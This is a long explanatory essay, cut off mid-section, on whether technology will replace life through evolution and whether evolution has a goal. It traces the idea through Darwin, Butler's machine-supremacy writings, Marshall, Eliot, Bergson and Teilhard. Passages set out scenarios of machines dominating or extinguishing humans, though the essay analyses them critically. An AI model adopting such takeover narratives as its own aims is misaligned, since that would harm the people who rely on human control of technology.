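# Will technology replace life as the dominant evolving system, and does evolution have a goal?

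## What the argument claims, and what evolution, fitness and goal mean

The succession argument holds that technology evolves faster than living organisms do and will therefore displace them, people included, as the dominant system on Earth. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published an early version in 1863, four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and biologists, engineers and AI researchers have kept returning to it since. Versions differ in detail, but most of them need four premises:

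1. Technology evolves by natural selection or something close to it. Designs vary, later designs inherit features from earlier ones, and some leave more copies than others.
2. Technology changes faster than organisms do.
3. Faster change produces systems that perform better at whatever decides competition.
4. Better performers displace the rest.

If all four premises hold, technology becomes dominant. The rate of change in premise 2 does not show that technology is improving. Hemlines, for example, change quickly without getting better. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 3, and premise 4 makes sense only if technology and organisms are competing for something.

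Writers often add that evolution was aiming at this result and that the result is good. Neither claim follows from the premises. A person can accept the forecast and regard it as a catastrophe, or believe that evolution has an aim that has nothing to do with machines. Even if nature had an aim, that alone would not give anyone a reason to share it.

### Lewontin's conditions, for a wolf and a bicycle

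Premise 1 relies on the geneticist Richard Lewontin's summary of Darwin's theory in *The Units of Selection* (1970), which gives three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), the differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction (differential fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population will change. Later versions loosen the heredity condition a little. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith points out that only the trait needs to be heritable, not fitness itself. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects fitness by then.

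In *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process* (2008), the philosopher Philip Brey uses wolves to illustrate how organisms evolve. Some wolves see better than others. Sharp-sighted wolves tend to leave more pups, and their pups tend to be sharp-sighted too, so sharp sight spreads.

The bicycle is an artefact that appears to evolve. In *The industrial evolution*, the physicist John Ziman (1996) compared a museum's bicycles with prehistoric stone axes and fossil horses. Each collection shows somewhat similar objects changing over time. Bicycles of the 1870s and 1880s varied in wheel size and drive, and makers copied most of what earlier makers had done. Riders came to prefer the low, chain-driven "safety" bicycle to the high-wheeler, and workshops built more safety bicycles. That looks like variation, heredity and differential fitness. But the horses resemble each other because they are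 related by reproductive descent, as Ziman notes, and it isn't obvious what links the bicycles instead.

Lewontin's list leaves this open because it names no mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin expressly allowed for a cultural one. *Light Will be Thrown* (2016), a survey of research on cultural evolution, gives the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for this generality, "substrate neutral", which means that anything with variation, selection and transmission can in principle evolve in Darwin's way, whatever it consists of. People often call this position universal Darwinism. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) extends the conditions to examples such as languages and legal systems, but cautions that many evolving structures, such as car designs, are not agents, and that others, such as political parties, cannot exist without people. So premise 1 could be true of nearly everything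 people make and still give the conclusion little support.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* adds a requirement that short versions of the list tend to omit: the variation must cause the difference in reproduction. If a bicycle design spreads only because a rival's factory burned down, its spread is due to luck. Biologists call the equivalent in organisms drift.

### Where the bicycle fits badly

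In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith starts from the ordinary idea of reproduction, in which specific existing individuals play the main causal role in producing a new individual of the same kind. A bicycle has no parent in this sense. The previous bicycle off the production line played no such role, and the drawing, the factory and the mechanic's know-how did but are not bicycles. The historian George Basalla, whose theory Brey discusses, accepted that human makers reproduce artefacts and thought the result similar enough to inheritance. The economic historian Joel Mokyr applied the evolutionary account to techniques instead of objects. A technique is a set of instructions for getting something done, and the knowledge behind it takes the place of the genes. This gives the bicycle something like a genotype, but the analogy is loose, because a person can master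 a technique when the knowledge behind it is held by someone else or has been lost.

Needing a maker probably does not disqualify the bicycle from Darwinian evolution. Infected cells make the new particles of retroviruses such as HIV, and the parent particle contributes its form but none of its matter. Retroviruses plainly evolve, so Godfrey-Smith concludes that Darwinian evolution does not require a material contribution from the parent. This supports premise 1 but creates a problem later in the argument. Godfrey-Smith notes that this kind of reproduction depends on other entities that reproduce differently, as a virus depends on cells. A technology that only people can build could not replace them without ending its own line. The succession argument therefore needs machines that can build machines, or people who remain in a subordinate role.

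Counting copies and generations is also difficult. A thousand identical bicycles from one factory could count as a thousand offspring or as one design getting bigger. Botanists have a similar dispute about aspen groves, in which hundreds of apparently separate trees grow from one root system, and some count the whole grove as a single individual. The choice of what to count affects any comparison of speeds, because "faster" can mean per year or per generation, and can refer to copying or to redesign.

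A simple case from Godfrey-Smith shows how much copying speed can matter. Types A and B each split into two offspring, A after one day and B after two. Every individual leaves the same number of offspring, yet A takes over. The growth factor per day, λ, comes from the equation

1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x),

where the sum runs over ages x in days, l(x) is the chance of surviving to age x, and m(x) is the number of offspring at that age. For A this gives 1 = 2/λ, so λ = 2. For B it gives 1 = 2/λ², so λ = √2, about 1.41. After ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. But this is an advantage in copying, and premise 2 concerns change in the design. The two can come apart: a bacterium may divide every half hour and stay much as it was, while an aircraft maker builds slowly and redesigns thoroughly.

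Basalla noted that artefact types combine easily, unlike most biological species. The motorcycle, for example, combined a bicycle frame with an engine from elsewhere, so its ancestry is a network rather than a single line. The anthropologist Robert Aunger, also in Brey's account, thought that such single-step combinations could produce complexity rapidly. If so, the ease of combining designs strengthens premise 2 but weakens premise 1, because the more freely designs mix, the harder it is to say which population is evolving.

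The oldest objection is that biological evolution has no foresight, while cultural change is largely intentional. *Light Will be Thrown* describes critics who make this objection and would rather call cultural change "Lamarckian", after the theory that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire in life. *The Fate of Evolutionary Archaeology* (2013) makes the point more precisely. A rat whose tail has been cut off still has young with tails of normal length, but a change someone makes to an artefact can pass straight into the next one. On this view, the mathematics of natural selection applies only where the inheritance of acquired changes is absent or negligible.

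Godfrey-Smith would count artefacts as evolving by selection, since selection can act on directed variation, even variation directed towards what is useful, though selection may then explain less. Brey compares the designer to an animal breeder, who has plans but incomplete control over the litter, and even less over what buyers will make of it. Both sides can be right, because bicycles may meet Lewontin's conditions while engineers' foresight produces most of the improvements. In that case, how fast technology improves depends largely on how fast engineers work, and what it improves at depends on what they and their customers want.

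### How far evolutionary thinking extends beyond biology

Philosophers of science are still working on the general question. The fullest recent treatment is Thomas Reydon's *The Scope of Evolutionary Thinking* (2025). Reydon argues that Lewontin's conditions are not a model of evolution, because they specify when natural selection will occur but not how it proceeds or what it will produce. Biologists generally recognise four main causes of evolutionary change (selection, drift, mutation and migration), and the mix differs from case to case. Fields that borrow from biology tend to take only the three conditions, producing what Reydon calls a "flattened" account.

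Programmers who write evolutionary algorithms, which search for good designs by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates, need only build a process that meets the conditions for evolution. Someone who wants to explain firms or technologies has to show that the world already contains such a process. The same requirement applies to the succession argument. Reydon doubts that economists have met it. A set of similar firms in one region is a type, like "predators", whereas an evolving population of wolves is held together by breeding and partly closed to outsiders, so a new trait can spread without being diluted. Many social scientists also replace reproduction with retention, meaning that a useful routine stays in use. Biologists still dispute whether natural selection requires reproduction. Reydon thinks the economists' problem can be solved but has not been yet.

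On this account, a style of thinking carries over from one field to another. It explains the forms of things by a process together with a history, and it applies where human design cannot fully explain those forms. For a bicycle, evolutionary explanation covers roughly what the designer's intentions leave unexplained. Brey similarly argues that a pan handle is curved because the designer wanted an easy grip, but that explaining how technology changes as a whole requires looking at constraints beyond any designer's intentions.

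The succession argument also assumes that technology will keep producing new things until it has overtaken life. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from premise 1. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) reports a growing consensus that variation, heredity and selection are enough only for a limited kind of evolution, which may stop producing anything fundamentally new.

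### Trends, end states, functions and goals

People who claim that evolution has a goal usually start with a pattern in history and conclude that there is a purpose behind it. Their reasoning involves four different ideas.

A trend is a lasting change in one direction. Racing bicycles, for example, have become lighter over the past century. We can observe this trend without knowing what caused it or whether it will continue.

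An end state is a condition that a process settles into from many different starting points, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. It doesn't require anyone to have wanted it. Selection can have something like an end state. Reydon explains that it would bring a population to the best possible fit with its environment if the environment stayed constant, the population were infinitely large and time were unlimited. Real environments change, chance moves finite populations away from the best fit, and the necessary mutations may not arrive in time, so organisms generally end up only adequately adapted.

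A part's function is what it is for. On one common account, the function of wolves' eyes is seeing because seeing helped wolves' ancestors to breed, which is partly why wolves have such eyes today. A function in this sense belongs to a trait with a history of selection. It does not follow that selection itself has a function.

An intended goal requires someone who represents an outcome in advance and acts to bring it about, as breeders and engineers do. Organisms also behave in goal-directed ways that natural selection produced without foresight, which biologists call teleonomy. The distinction is easy to miss in technology because people act on intentions throughout it, but technological change as a whole does not have a goal just because engineers do. Traffic jams, for example, result from car makers trying to sell cars and drivers trying to get to work, though no one intended the jams.

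### What "superior" and "dominant" could mean

Premise 3, that faster change makes systems "better", also conflates several ideas. In biology, fitness is the expected number of offspring or copies that a variant leaves in a given environment, so a variant's advantage can change with the environment. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, in which strands of RNA copied themselves with the help of an enzyme. With a chemical that inhibits copying present, the ordinary strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

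Greater complexity, whether measured by the number of parts, kinds of part or connections between them, is different from greater fitness. Tapeworms, for example, are thriving even though they have lost the gut their ancestors had. Intelligence, the ability to solve problems, is different from both. Like any ability, it has drawbacks, just as larger eyes gather more light but are more fragile and take more energy to maintain. Whether complexity or intelligence raises fitness depends on the circumstances. "Better" is either relative to a purpose, as in a better racing bicycle, or a judgement of value, and nobody thinks a drug-resistant virus is better just because it is spreading.

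Premise 4 is trivially true if "better performers" are defined as the ones that displace others, but it is a substantial claim that could turn out false if they are the faster calculators or the stronger lifters.

"Dominant" needs the same treatment. A writer who calls technology dominant, or predicts that it will be, might mean that it has the largest share of any of these:

- mass, or the number of individuals or copies
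- energy use
- land and raw materials
- information stored or processed
- economically valuable work
- control over what happens, including what happens to the other system

Another possible measure is the ability to persist alone. It is not a share of anything, but it matters a great deal to whether one system could replace the other. The measures can disagree, since a breeder's dogs can outnumber and outweigh the breeder and still decide very little.

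Everything else can also survive, and even grow, when one type has a large share. Lewontin stresses that natural selection does not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster. In the example of types A and B, the slower type falls from half of the population to about 3 per cent in ten days, while its numbers multiply by 32. It will disappear only if something runs short or the faster type harms it. To infer replacement from a shrinking share, the argument therefore needs an extra premise about what organisms and machines both need, and how much of it there is.

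## Darwin, Samuel Butler and the first argument for machine supremacy, 1859–1900

Before Darwin, people who compared organisms with machines often did so to show that God had designed them. In *Natural Theology* (1802), the clergyman William Paley argued that an eye, like a watch, has parts too well fitted to their task to have come together by accident, so both must have had a maker. Darwin agreed that the parts were well fitted but attributed this to natural selection, which can produce an eye over enough generations without anyone planning it. A variation spreads because it helps its owner now, whether or not it might lead to something grander later.

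Other naturalists had placed the purpose inside living things. The French zoologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held in 1809 that life has a built-in tendency to become more complex. He then had to explain why simple organisms still existed, and answered that nature keeps producing new ones from non-living matter. Darwin didn't need this explanation, because selection can leave an organism simple if complexity wouldn't benefit it. In later editions of the *Origin*, he pointed out that an intestinal worm would gain nothing from being highly organised.

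Darwin was less consistent about progress than this suggests. Near the end of the *Origin*, he predicted that "all corporeal and mental endowments will tend to progress towards perfection", and he kept the prediction through all six editions. He also called later species "higher" in so far as they had beaten earlier ones in the race for life. One example was New Zealand, where European plants and animals were displacing native ones. British species were higher in that sense, but Darwin added that no naturalist could have foreseen the result by examining the two sets. "Higher" here means little more than "better at competing", which is the trivial reading of the succession argument's fourth premise.

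Darwin was firmer in a letter of December 1872 to the American palaeontologist Alpheus Hyatt, writing that "no innate tendency to progressive development exists" and that writers seldom define what they mean by the phrase. He also explained degraded forms as organisms readapting to simpler conditions. The statements are compatible if "perfection" means a good fit with a way of life, because species can then become better adapted without all evolving toward the same end.

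In "Progress: Its Law and Cause" (1857), the English philosopher Herbert Spencer defined progress as change from the uniform to the varied, in the solar system as much as in animals, societies and industry. He argued that every force has more than one effect, so differences multiply. This law applies to steam engines as well as mammals, and it makes progress necessary. Natural selection does not make progress necessary, because a simple animal such as a worm may gain no advantage from becoming more complex.

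The Harvard botanist Asa Gray, Darwin's main ally in America, saw another place for purpose, in the variations that selection chooses among. In 1860 nobody knew what caused them, so Gray advised Darwin to assume that variation had been led along beneficial lines, which left room for God to guide evolution. Darwin replied in 1868 by comparing selection to a builder who makes a house from stones that have fallen off a cliff. Each stone has its shape for some physical reason, but that reason has nothing to do with the house. Darwin's view has held up for organisms, but Gray's fits technology better because engineers produce variations with a use in mind.

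### Orthogenesis

Many naturalists in the late nineteenth century accepted evolution but doubted that natural selection was its main cause. The Swiss botanist Carl Nägeli proposed an "inner perfecting principle" in 1884. In 1893 the German biologist Wilhelm Haacke coined the word orthogenesis (from the Greek for "straight" and "origin") for the theory that an inner force drives lineages in a fixed direction. The zoologist Theodor Eimer popularized the word in an 1898 book.

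They had real observations to explain. Fossil horses seemed to change in one direction for millions of years, which seemed odd if variation occurred in all directions. Eimer studied the colours of butterflies and found regular trends that did not seem to help the insects survive. Some lineages even appeared to keep changing in one direction until the change drove them extinct, and the usual example was the Irish elk with its enormous antlers. If selection preserves only what is useful, a useless or harmful trend needs some other cause. That reasoning is sound, but a trait was often called useless only because nobody had yet found its use, and biologists abandoned the theory in the twentieth century.

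Orthogenesis did not have to involve a goal. Eimer thought that physical causes, acting through the laws of growth, kept a lineage evolving in the same direction.

### Butler's letter of 1863

Gray also wrote what may be the first published comparison between Darwinian evolution and technology, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines. In July 1860 Gray described how owners alter their boats, keep the best sort for each use and let the intermediate sorts disappear. Gray wrote that "if boats could engender", they would pass on the alterations as cattle do. Boats can't reproduce, however, which was a problem Samuel Butler had to address.

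Butler had gone to New Zealand in 1859 after Cambridge, instead of entering the church, and was running a remote sheep station when the *Origin* arrived. *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863 as a letter signed "Cellarius". In it Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had followed animals as animals had followed plants. It had developed from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world. Butler thought that a skilled naturalist could sort machines into genera and species, trace the links between them and point out useless parts left over from earlier designs. He argued that machines were selected by their usefulness to people, as organisms were by natural selection. Watches, he wrote, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and clocks might die out like the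 great reptiles if everyone came to use watches.

Butler then argued that machinery had advanced with "gigantic strides" while animals and plants had advanced slowly. The letter offers no other evidence on speed. It gives no unit for measuring change and no animal lineage to compare with the lever and the ship.

Butler moved straight from speed to supremacy. He wrote that people were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would one day serve machines as intellect had served humanity. People would eventually find themselves the inferior race, weaker than the machines and less self-controlled, since machines would have no envy, greed or guilt. Butler gave no argument for why machines that regulate themselves would come to rule. A better governor keeps a steam engine's speed steadier, but it gives the engine no control over the factory.

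People would survive under this arrangement. They would be to machines what dogs and horses are to people, and Butler expected the machines to treat them kindly, because machines would need people to build, feed and repair them. He wavered on whether machines would always depend on people to reproduce. He wrote in the letter that the birth of machines "will remain always in our hands", but soon afterwards he allowed that machines might develop reproductive organs, since people wanted them to, and noted that machinery already helped to make machinery. As long as people do the building, they can in principle stop, so machine supremacy depends on their never choosing to stop.

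Butler wanted the human race to destroy every machine at once. Every day more people were spending their lives tending machines, he argued, so machine supremacy was only a question of time. If anyone objected that destroying the machines was impossible, he took the objection as proof that people were already slaves. This works as a joke but is a poor argument, because no reply could count against it. His point does hold in a weaker form, since a society can come to depend on a technology so heavily that giving it up would be ruinous, whether or not machines are in charge.

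In the letter to *The Press*, Butler also described the machines as morally better than people, but he still wanted them destroyed. Later writers who judged machines to be better often also thought they should replace people.

### The Book of the Machines

Butler rewrote the letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The novel's narrator finds a hidden country whose people destroyed their machines about five hundred years earlier, in a civil war said to have halved the population. He translates the treatise that led to the conflict.

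*The Book of the Machines*, the first of three chapters on the subject, opens with an argument about consciousness. The treatise's Erewhonian author imagines someone looking at the young Earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust. The observer would have thought consciousness impossible there, yet it later appeared. The author concludes that the steam engine's present lack of consciousness, or near lack of it, does not rule out conscious machines later. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that machine minds are impossible, but it gives no reason to think them likely.

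This chapter also contains the closest Butler comes to a measurement. The treatise supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and compares this with the progress machines have made in the last thousand, which is one twenty-thousandth of the time. But calculating the speed of change also requires the amount of change, which Butler didn't have. Nobody in 1872 could say whether the steam engine had changed more from the lever than the horse had from the mollusc, or what units to use for the comparison.

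Butler took much more care over the objection that machines cannot reproduce. The treatise argues that a reproductive system is simply a system for reproduction, and that other machines already make most machines. People have to take part, but red clover also needs bumblebees to fertilise it, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. Darwin had used the same example in the *Origin*.

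Clover, like the retrovirus, reproduces with help, but this doesn't settle whether machines reproduce, because the bee only carries pollen. The seed contains what makes it grow into clover, whereas the plan of a steam engine is in drawings and in engineers' heads. Bees would be comparable to engineers only if they redesigned the clover every few years.

A second objection is that machines don't produce their own kind, since a thimble is made by a machine and not by another thimble. The treatise answers that a butterfly doesn't lay butterflies either, but an egg, which becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis. This reply is weaker, because the butterfly's cycle eventually produces another butterfly, while a thimble produces nothing.

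Butler's last and best answer is that a complicated machine is really "a city or society", in which each part has its own special breeders and another set of machines puts the parts together. No steam engine makes a steam engine, but a country's workshops together can produce nearly everything they contain. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes this as the collective reproduction of a mixed group of machines, rather than one machine copying itself. The idea is ingenious, but natural selection needs a population of competitors, and if a whole industry is what reproduces, there may be only one or a handful.

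Butler also included in the treatise a reply to the most natural objection, that machines must always remain servants because people scrap any machine that stops serving them. The reply is that the servant becomes the master by small steps. If people lost every tool and all knowledge of how to make tools, nearly everyone would be dead in six weeks. The machines, in Butler's words, "have got man to do their struggling for them". Anyone who neglects them falls behind competitors who don't, so people can't easily give up machines one by one either.

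This is probably Butler's strongest argument on the subject, and it doesn't require machines to have a will. Competition eliminates firms and armies with poor equipment, and good equipment spreads with the winners. In the novel's civil war, for example, even the enemies of machinery used every known improvement in weapons and invented several new ones.

In the last of the three chapters, *The Machines*, some Erewhonians are willing to accept machine supremacy. They argue that domesticated people would be well fed, that the change would be too gradual to hurt anyone's pride, and that it was unlikely within ten thousand years. The treatise's author is horrified but offers no counterargument. He finds the thought of being surpassed by machines as unbearable as learning that an ancestor of a million years ago was not human. He then calls for the destruction of all inventions of the previous three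 hundred years. After years of arguing over a type of mangle popular with washerwomen, the country settles on 271 years.

### Machines as limbs

Butler had already argued the opposite in *Lucubratio Ebria* (roughly "drunken night-thoughts"), published in *The Press* on 29 July 1865. There he said it was a mistake to follow "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself, in treating machines as separate beings that will triumph over humanity.

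On this account, machines are extra limbs. Chance and selection shaped the bodies of other animals over millions of years, without any forethought by the animals. Then an ape used a stick as a lever and a weapon, and became the ancestor of the "machinate mammal", Butler's term for humans. Butler compared a train to a giant's foot that five hundred passengers can own together. Bees seem to stay the same from century to century because their bodies change slowly and they have never learned to add to them. Without machines, people would advance no faster than other animals. The letter of 1863 treated the rapid change of machines as a threat to humanity, whereas this account treats it as the way humans evolve.

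If machines are extra limbs, they separate the rich, who can add a steamship to their bodies, from the poor, who cannot. Butler therefore proposed, not altogether seriously, to measure people by the horsepower they could pay for. In *Erewhon*, a second writer presents this theory in the only serious reply to the treatise against machines. He fears only that machines will make people so equal in power that weak bodies survive and multiply, until the human body becomes a useless remnant.

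The two theories describe the same machines but differ over whose interests decide which machines spread. If an engine spreads only when it benefits its owners, "limb" is a good description. But competition can spread engines that don't benefit their owners, as when every factory buys one because the others have, and all end up worse off. Even then it is a stretch to say that the engines have won, because a steam engine gains nothing from being common. The theory of limbs would fail more plainly if machines could build and maintain themselves, because they could then outlive their owners and go on making more machines.

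Butler later said that this second view of machines led to his theory in *Life and Habit* (1877). If people make tools through effort and foresight, perhaps organisms made their organs in a similar way, through habits that their descendants inherit as a kind of memory. This theory is closer to Lamarck's than to Darwin's, and Butler broke with Darwin over it. Butler, the first writer to argue at length for machine supremacy, had put purpose back into evolution, though he placed it in individual creatures and gave evolution no final goal.

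### How seriously Butler meant it

The machine chapters are satire, but their target is less clear. Reviewers thought Butler was mocking Darwin. In the preface to the second edition, Butler denied this, professed "the most profound admiration" for Darwin's theory, and hinted that his target was another book, which he accused of a "specious misuse of analogy". He told Darwin privately in 1872 that he meant Bishop Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity, and that the idea about machines had begun as a joke.

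Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, goes through the treatise argument by argument and finds that some of them contradict each other. For example, the treatise attributes something like free will to engines that break down, but a few pages later denies that anyone has free will, including engine drivers. Atmore thinks the satire is aimed largely at reasoning by analogy. Paley had argued from the likeness between animals and machines to a designer, and Butler used the same likeness to draw the opposite conclusion, which suggests that it is weak evidence for either.

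*Babbage Meets Darwin* takes the speeches in *Erewhon* as representative of Butler's own thinking because they grew out of his earlier essays. That seems too simple, since the earlier essays disagree with each other, and the Erewhonian who wrote the treatise on machines relies on evolution to show what they may become but cannot bear the thought of non-human ancestors. Butler was probably playing with an idea that was also somewhat worrying. His argument could still be good even if he was joking, and later writers took it up seriously.

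### What the argument had and what it lacked

Butler already had most of the modern succession argument. His version includes premise 1, that machines vary, later ones inherit features from earlier ones, and people keep the useful ones. Premise 2, that machines change faster, gets the most emphasis in the treatise. Butler mostly assumed premise 3, that faster change makes machines better at whatever decides the contest. Instead of the displacement in premise 4, he described a milder outcome in which machines become dominant, in the sense of controlling what happens, and people live on as livestock or servants. Because people remain to build them, the machines' line can continue.

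Butler did not present machines as evolution's purpose. In the letter, he asks where the "mighty movement" is heading and answers by adding machines to the series of minerals, plants and animals. The treatise adds that fire was once "the end of all things", and later rocks and water were. If every stage can look final to an observer living in it, machines have no better claim to be the goal than people do.

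Butler gave no measure of speed, so premise 2 remained an impression. A larger gap is that no machine in his writings designs another. The machinery that "begets" machinery in 1863 is the lathe and the steam hammer, which shape parts to a pattern someone has drawn. Every improvement still comes from a person, and Butler does not explain why improvement should continue without engineers or work against them.

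Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, came closer to filling this gap in about 1867, in a talk to a Cambridge discussion club that *Babbage Meets Darwin* reconstructs. Marshall imagined a machine that learns. When two of its wheels turn together, it links them with a band that tightens with each repetition, so that later one wheel tends to turn the other. Such a machine might also make others like itself, with small accidental differences, and those best at finding fuel would last longest. Variation and selection among these machines no longer depend on a human customer. Marshall also thought that a powerful enough machine might discover laws of nature unknown to people and dig its own coal. Few people heard the talk, and it remained unpublished until 1994.

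The novelist George Eliot brought the idea of machine supremacy to a wider public in 1879 with *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*. In one chapter, the narrator foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves, drive people to extinction, and carry on their intricate work without consciousness. This is much bleaker than Butler's picture of humans as well-kept livestock. In 1891 the American writer Wilford Hall raised the obvious objection that no inventor builds a machine and expects it to evolve inventions more complex than itself. About fifty years later, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how a machine could do this in principle.

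## How biology came to do without a goal, 1900–1972

In 1900 many biologists doubted that natural selection could produce anything complicated, and theories that an inner drive guided evolution were still respectable. By the early 1970s hardly any working biologist held such a theory. Anyone who claims that evolution was heading for machines, or for anything else, needs a reason to expect it to have a direction. The reason could be a force that pushes or pulls lineages along, or selection itself, if selection always improves what it acts on. Biologists dropped the idea of such a force fairly quickly once they had a working theory of heredity. The idea that selection always improves things is harder to dismiss, because a theorem seems to prove it.

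### Bergson's impetus

The French philosopher Henri Bergson made a careful case for a drive behind evolution in *Creative Evolution* (1907), which relies less on purpose than its reputation suggests. Bergson thought it futile to look for a goal of life in the human sense, because such a goal is a model that exists beforehand and only has to be carried out. He objected that this would make the future already settled, as strict mechanism also would. He proposed instead that all living things share an original impetus, the *élan vital*, which has split into separate lines as a gust of wind splits at a street corner. He attributed the harmony among living things to this common origin rather than to a shared goal.

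Bergson proposed a test of whether evolution only accumulates accidents. If it does, two lineages that separated long ago should not build the same complicated organ. Yet the scallop, a mollusc, has an eye with a retina, a cornea and a lens made of cells, and part of its retina is even back to front, like a vertebrate's. Molluscs and vertebrates separated long before either had such an eye. Bergson compared the two lineages to two people wandering at random. It would not be surprising if they met, but it would be very strange if they had followed identical zigzags all the way.

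He then considered the possible replies. If variations are tiny, a slightly better retina is no use until the rest of the eye and the brain change to match, so selection would not preserve it. If variations are large, all the parts must change at once and still fit together. Another reply is that the same problem calls for the same solution, but Bergson answered that solving problems takes something like intelligence. He concluded that the impetus passes from one generation of germ cells to the next and causes the variations that accumulate. This is close to Eimer's orthogenesis, except that Eimer thought physical and chemical causes were enough and Bergson added a psychological one.

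Bergson's argument works against accident alone, but not against selection, which can build an eye through steps that are each useful without the next. A patch of light-sensitive cells helps an animal a little, a patch sunk in a pit shows where the light is coming from, and a pit with a narrow opening gives a rough image. Light behaves the same way for scallops and people, so there are only a few good ways to build an eye, and lineages can reach them without aiming to. The two eyes are also less alike than Bergson thought. A scallop's eye forms its image mainly with a curved mirror behind the retina, rather than with its lens.

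Bergson admitted that his account made sense only in retrospect, because life creates its path as it evolves. So even if he was right about the impetus, nobody could use it to predict what will come after people.

### Teilhard's Omega Point

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who helped to discover the "Peking Man" fossils in China, was willing to forecast. His superiors forbade him to publish his philosophical work, so his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man* (Teilhard de Chardin, 1955), appeared only after his death. The biologist Julian Huxley, a friend and admirer, explained its reasoning in his introduction to the English edition. Teilhard argued that minds evolved gradually, as bodies did, so something mind-like must be present in all matter. His law of complexity and consciousness states that this mind-like quality intensifies as matter becomes more elaborately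 organised, from atoms to molecules, cells and animals with brains.

The law let Teilhard judge the direction of evolution by looking at nervous systems. In *Some Reflections on Progress*, he argued that the continuing "cerebralization" of animals refuted the many biologists who held that life changes in no particular direction.

Teilhard de Chardin thought the pattern of evolution changed when people arrived. Earlier lineages had diverged, each into its own speciality, but he believed people were drawn together because they could reflect on their thoughts and share them. Their ideas also could not spread outwards for ever without meeting, because the Earth is a sphere. He called the result the noosphere, a layer of collective thought around the planet. *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947) describes this layer as having its own heredity, carried by schools and libraries instead of chromosomes,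 and its own machinery. Other animals had turned their limbs into tools, such as hooves and pincers, and could not reverse the change. People made tools separate from the body, and Teilhard thought all the machines on Earth were now joining into "a single, vast, organized mechanism".

This resembles Butler's theory that machines are extra limbs, with the whole species sharing one body. In it, machines free people to think and connect them into something like a brain, but do not replace anyone. Teilhard expected the process to end at the Omega Point, where individual minds unite in a higher consciousness without losing themselves. *The Cosmo-Mystic* explains that he identified Omega with the Christ of Christian revelation.

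### Medawar's attack and a partial defence

The book was a sensation. The British biologist Peter Medawar (1961) reviewed it under the same title, *The Phenomenon of Man*, and called the greater part of it nonsense. Some of the review simply abuses Teilhard's prose, but Medawar's serious complaint was that Teilhard claimed to be writing science while using words such as "energy" and "tension" as metaphors. Teilhard wrote of a "radial" or psychic energy that grows with complexity, but nobody could measure it. He also wrote that complexity increases in geometrical progression, though complexity has no unit that could double.

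Medawar's best point is that Teilhard selected evidence that fit his claim. In Medawar's words, Teilhard found evolution moving towards larger brains in every line "except only in those in which it does not occur". Teilhard left out plants because they have no nerves, and insects were hard to reconcile with the trend. One could use the same method to argue that evolution is heading towards wings, by following the birds and leaving out everything that stayed on the ground. Teilhard's standard of proof made this selection easy to miss. In *The Position of Man in Nature and the Significance of Human Socialization* he took greater coherence as an infallible sign of greater truth, but a coherent account can still be false.

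Medawar conceded that evolution often increases order and that a fertilised human egg contains richer genetic instructions than a bacterium. He thought "radial energy" could be translated as information content, provided nobody then called it consciousness.

The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky was a more sympathetic critic, but he reached much the same verdict on the biology. In *Teilhard de Chardin and the Orientation of Evolution* (1968), he shared Teilhard's wish to join science and religion, but noticed that Teilhard's own best description of evolution was "groping". A species that gropes sometimes finds a new way to live and sometimes dies out. If an inner force directed every lineage, extinction would be inexplicable. Dobzhansky still thought it intuitively evident that life as a whole had progressed, though he admitted that no biologist had managed to define progress rigorously. He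 added that higher organisms had not always replaced lower ones and often live alongside them, so anyone who argues that machines will succeed life has to explain why machines would be different.

In *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin* (2021), the philosopher Clément Vidal keeps Teilhard's idea that evolution has a direction but drops the idea that the future pulls it along. On his account, human groups grew larger because larger and better-run groups outcompeted the others, not because the noosphere was drawing them on. Vidal compares evolution to rain falling on a mountain. Nobody can predict the path of a drop, and some drops end up in lakes, but the water goes down. It also doesn't all have to arrive at one Omega Point. This is a much better theory than Teilhard's, but it needs something to play the part of gravity. Vidal suggests a mixture of selection, cooperation and the capacity to evolve,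 which together raise average fitness. Whether selection can be relied on to raise average fitness is a mathematical question.

### Genes, horses and the end of the inner drive

Orthogenesis had appealed partly because selection looked too weak. Most nineteenth-century naturalists thought parents' traits blend in their offspring, which would halve the variation in each generation and soon leave little for selection to act on. Gregor Mendel's experiments, which botanists rediscovered in 1900, showed that parents pass on hereditary factors whole. Between 1918 and 1932, Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright founded population genetics by working out what this meant for populations.

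An advantage too small for any naturalist to notice can produce a large and steady trend. Suppose a variant leaves 1 per cent more offspring than its rival, and offspring have the same type as their parent. The ratio of the variant to its rival then grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. For the variant to go from one in a thousand of the population to 999 in a thousand, the ratio must grow about a millionfold, which takes some 1,400 generations. For horses that is roughly ten thousand years, which is hardly visible in the fossil record.

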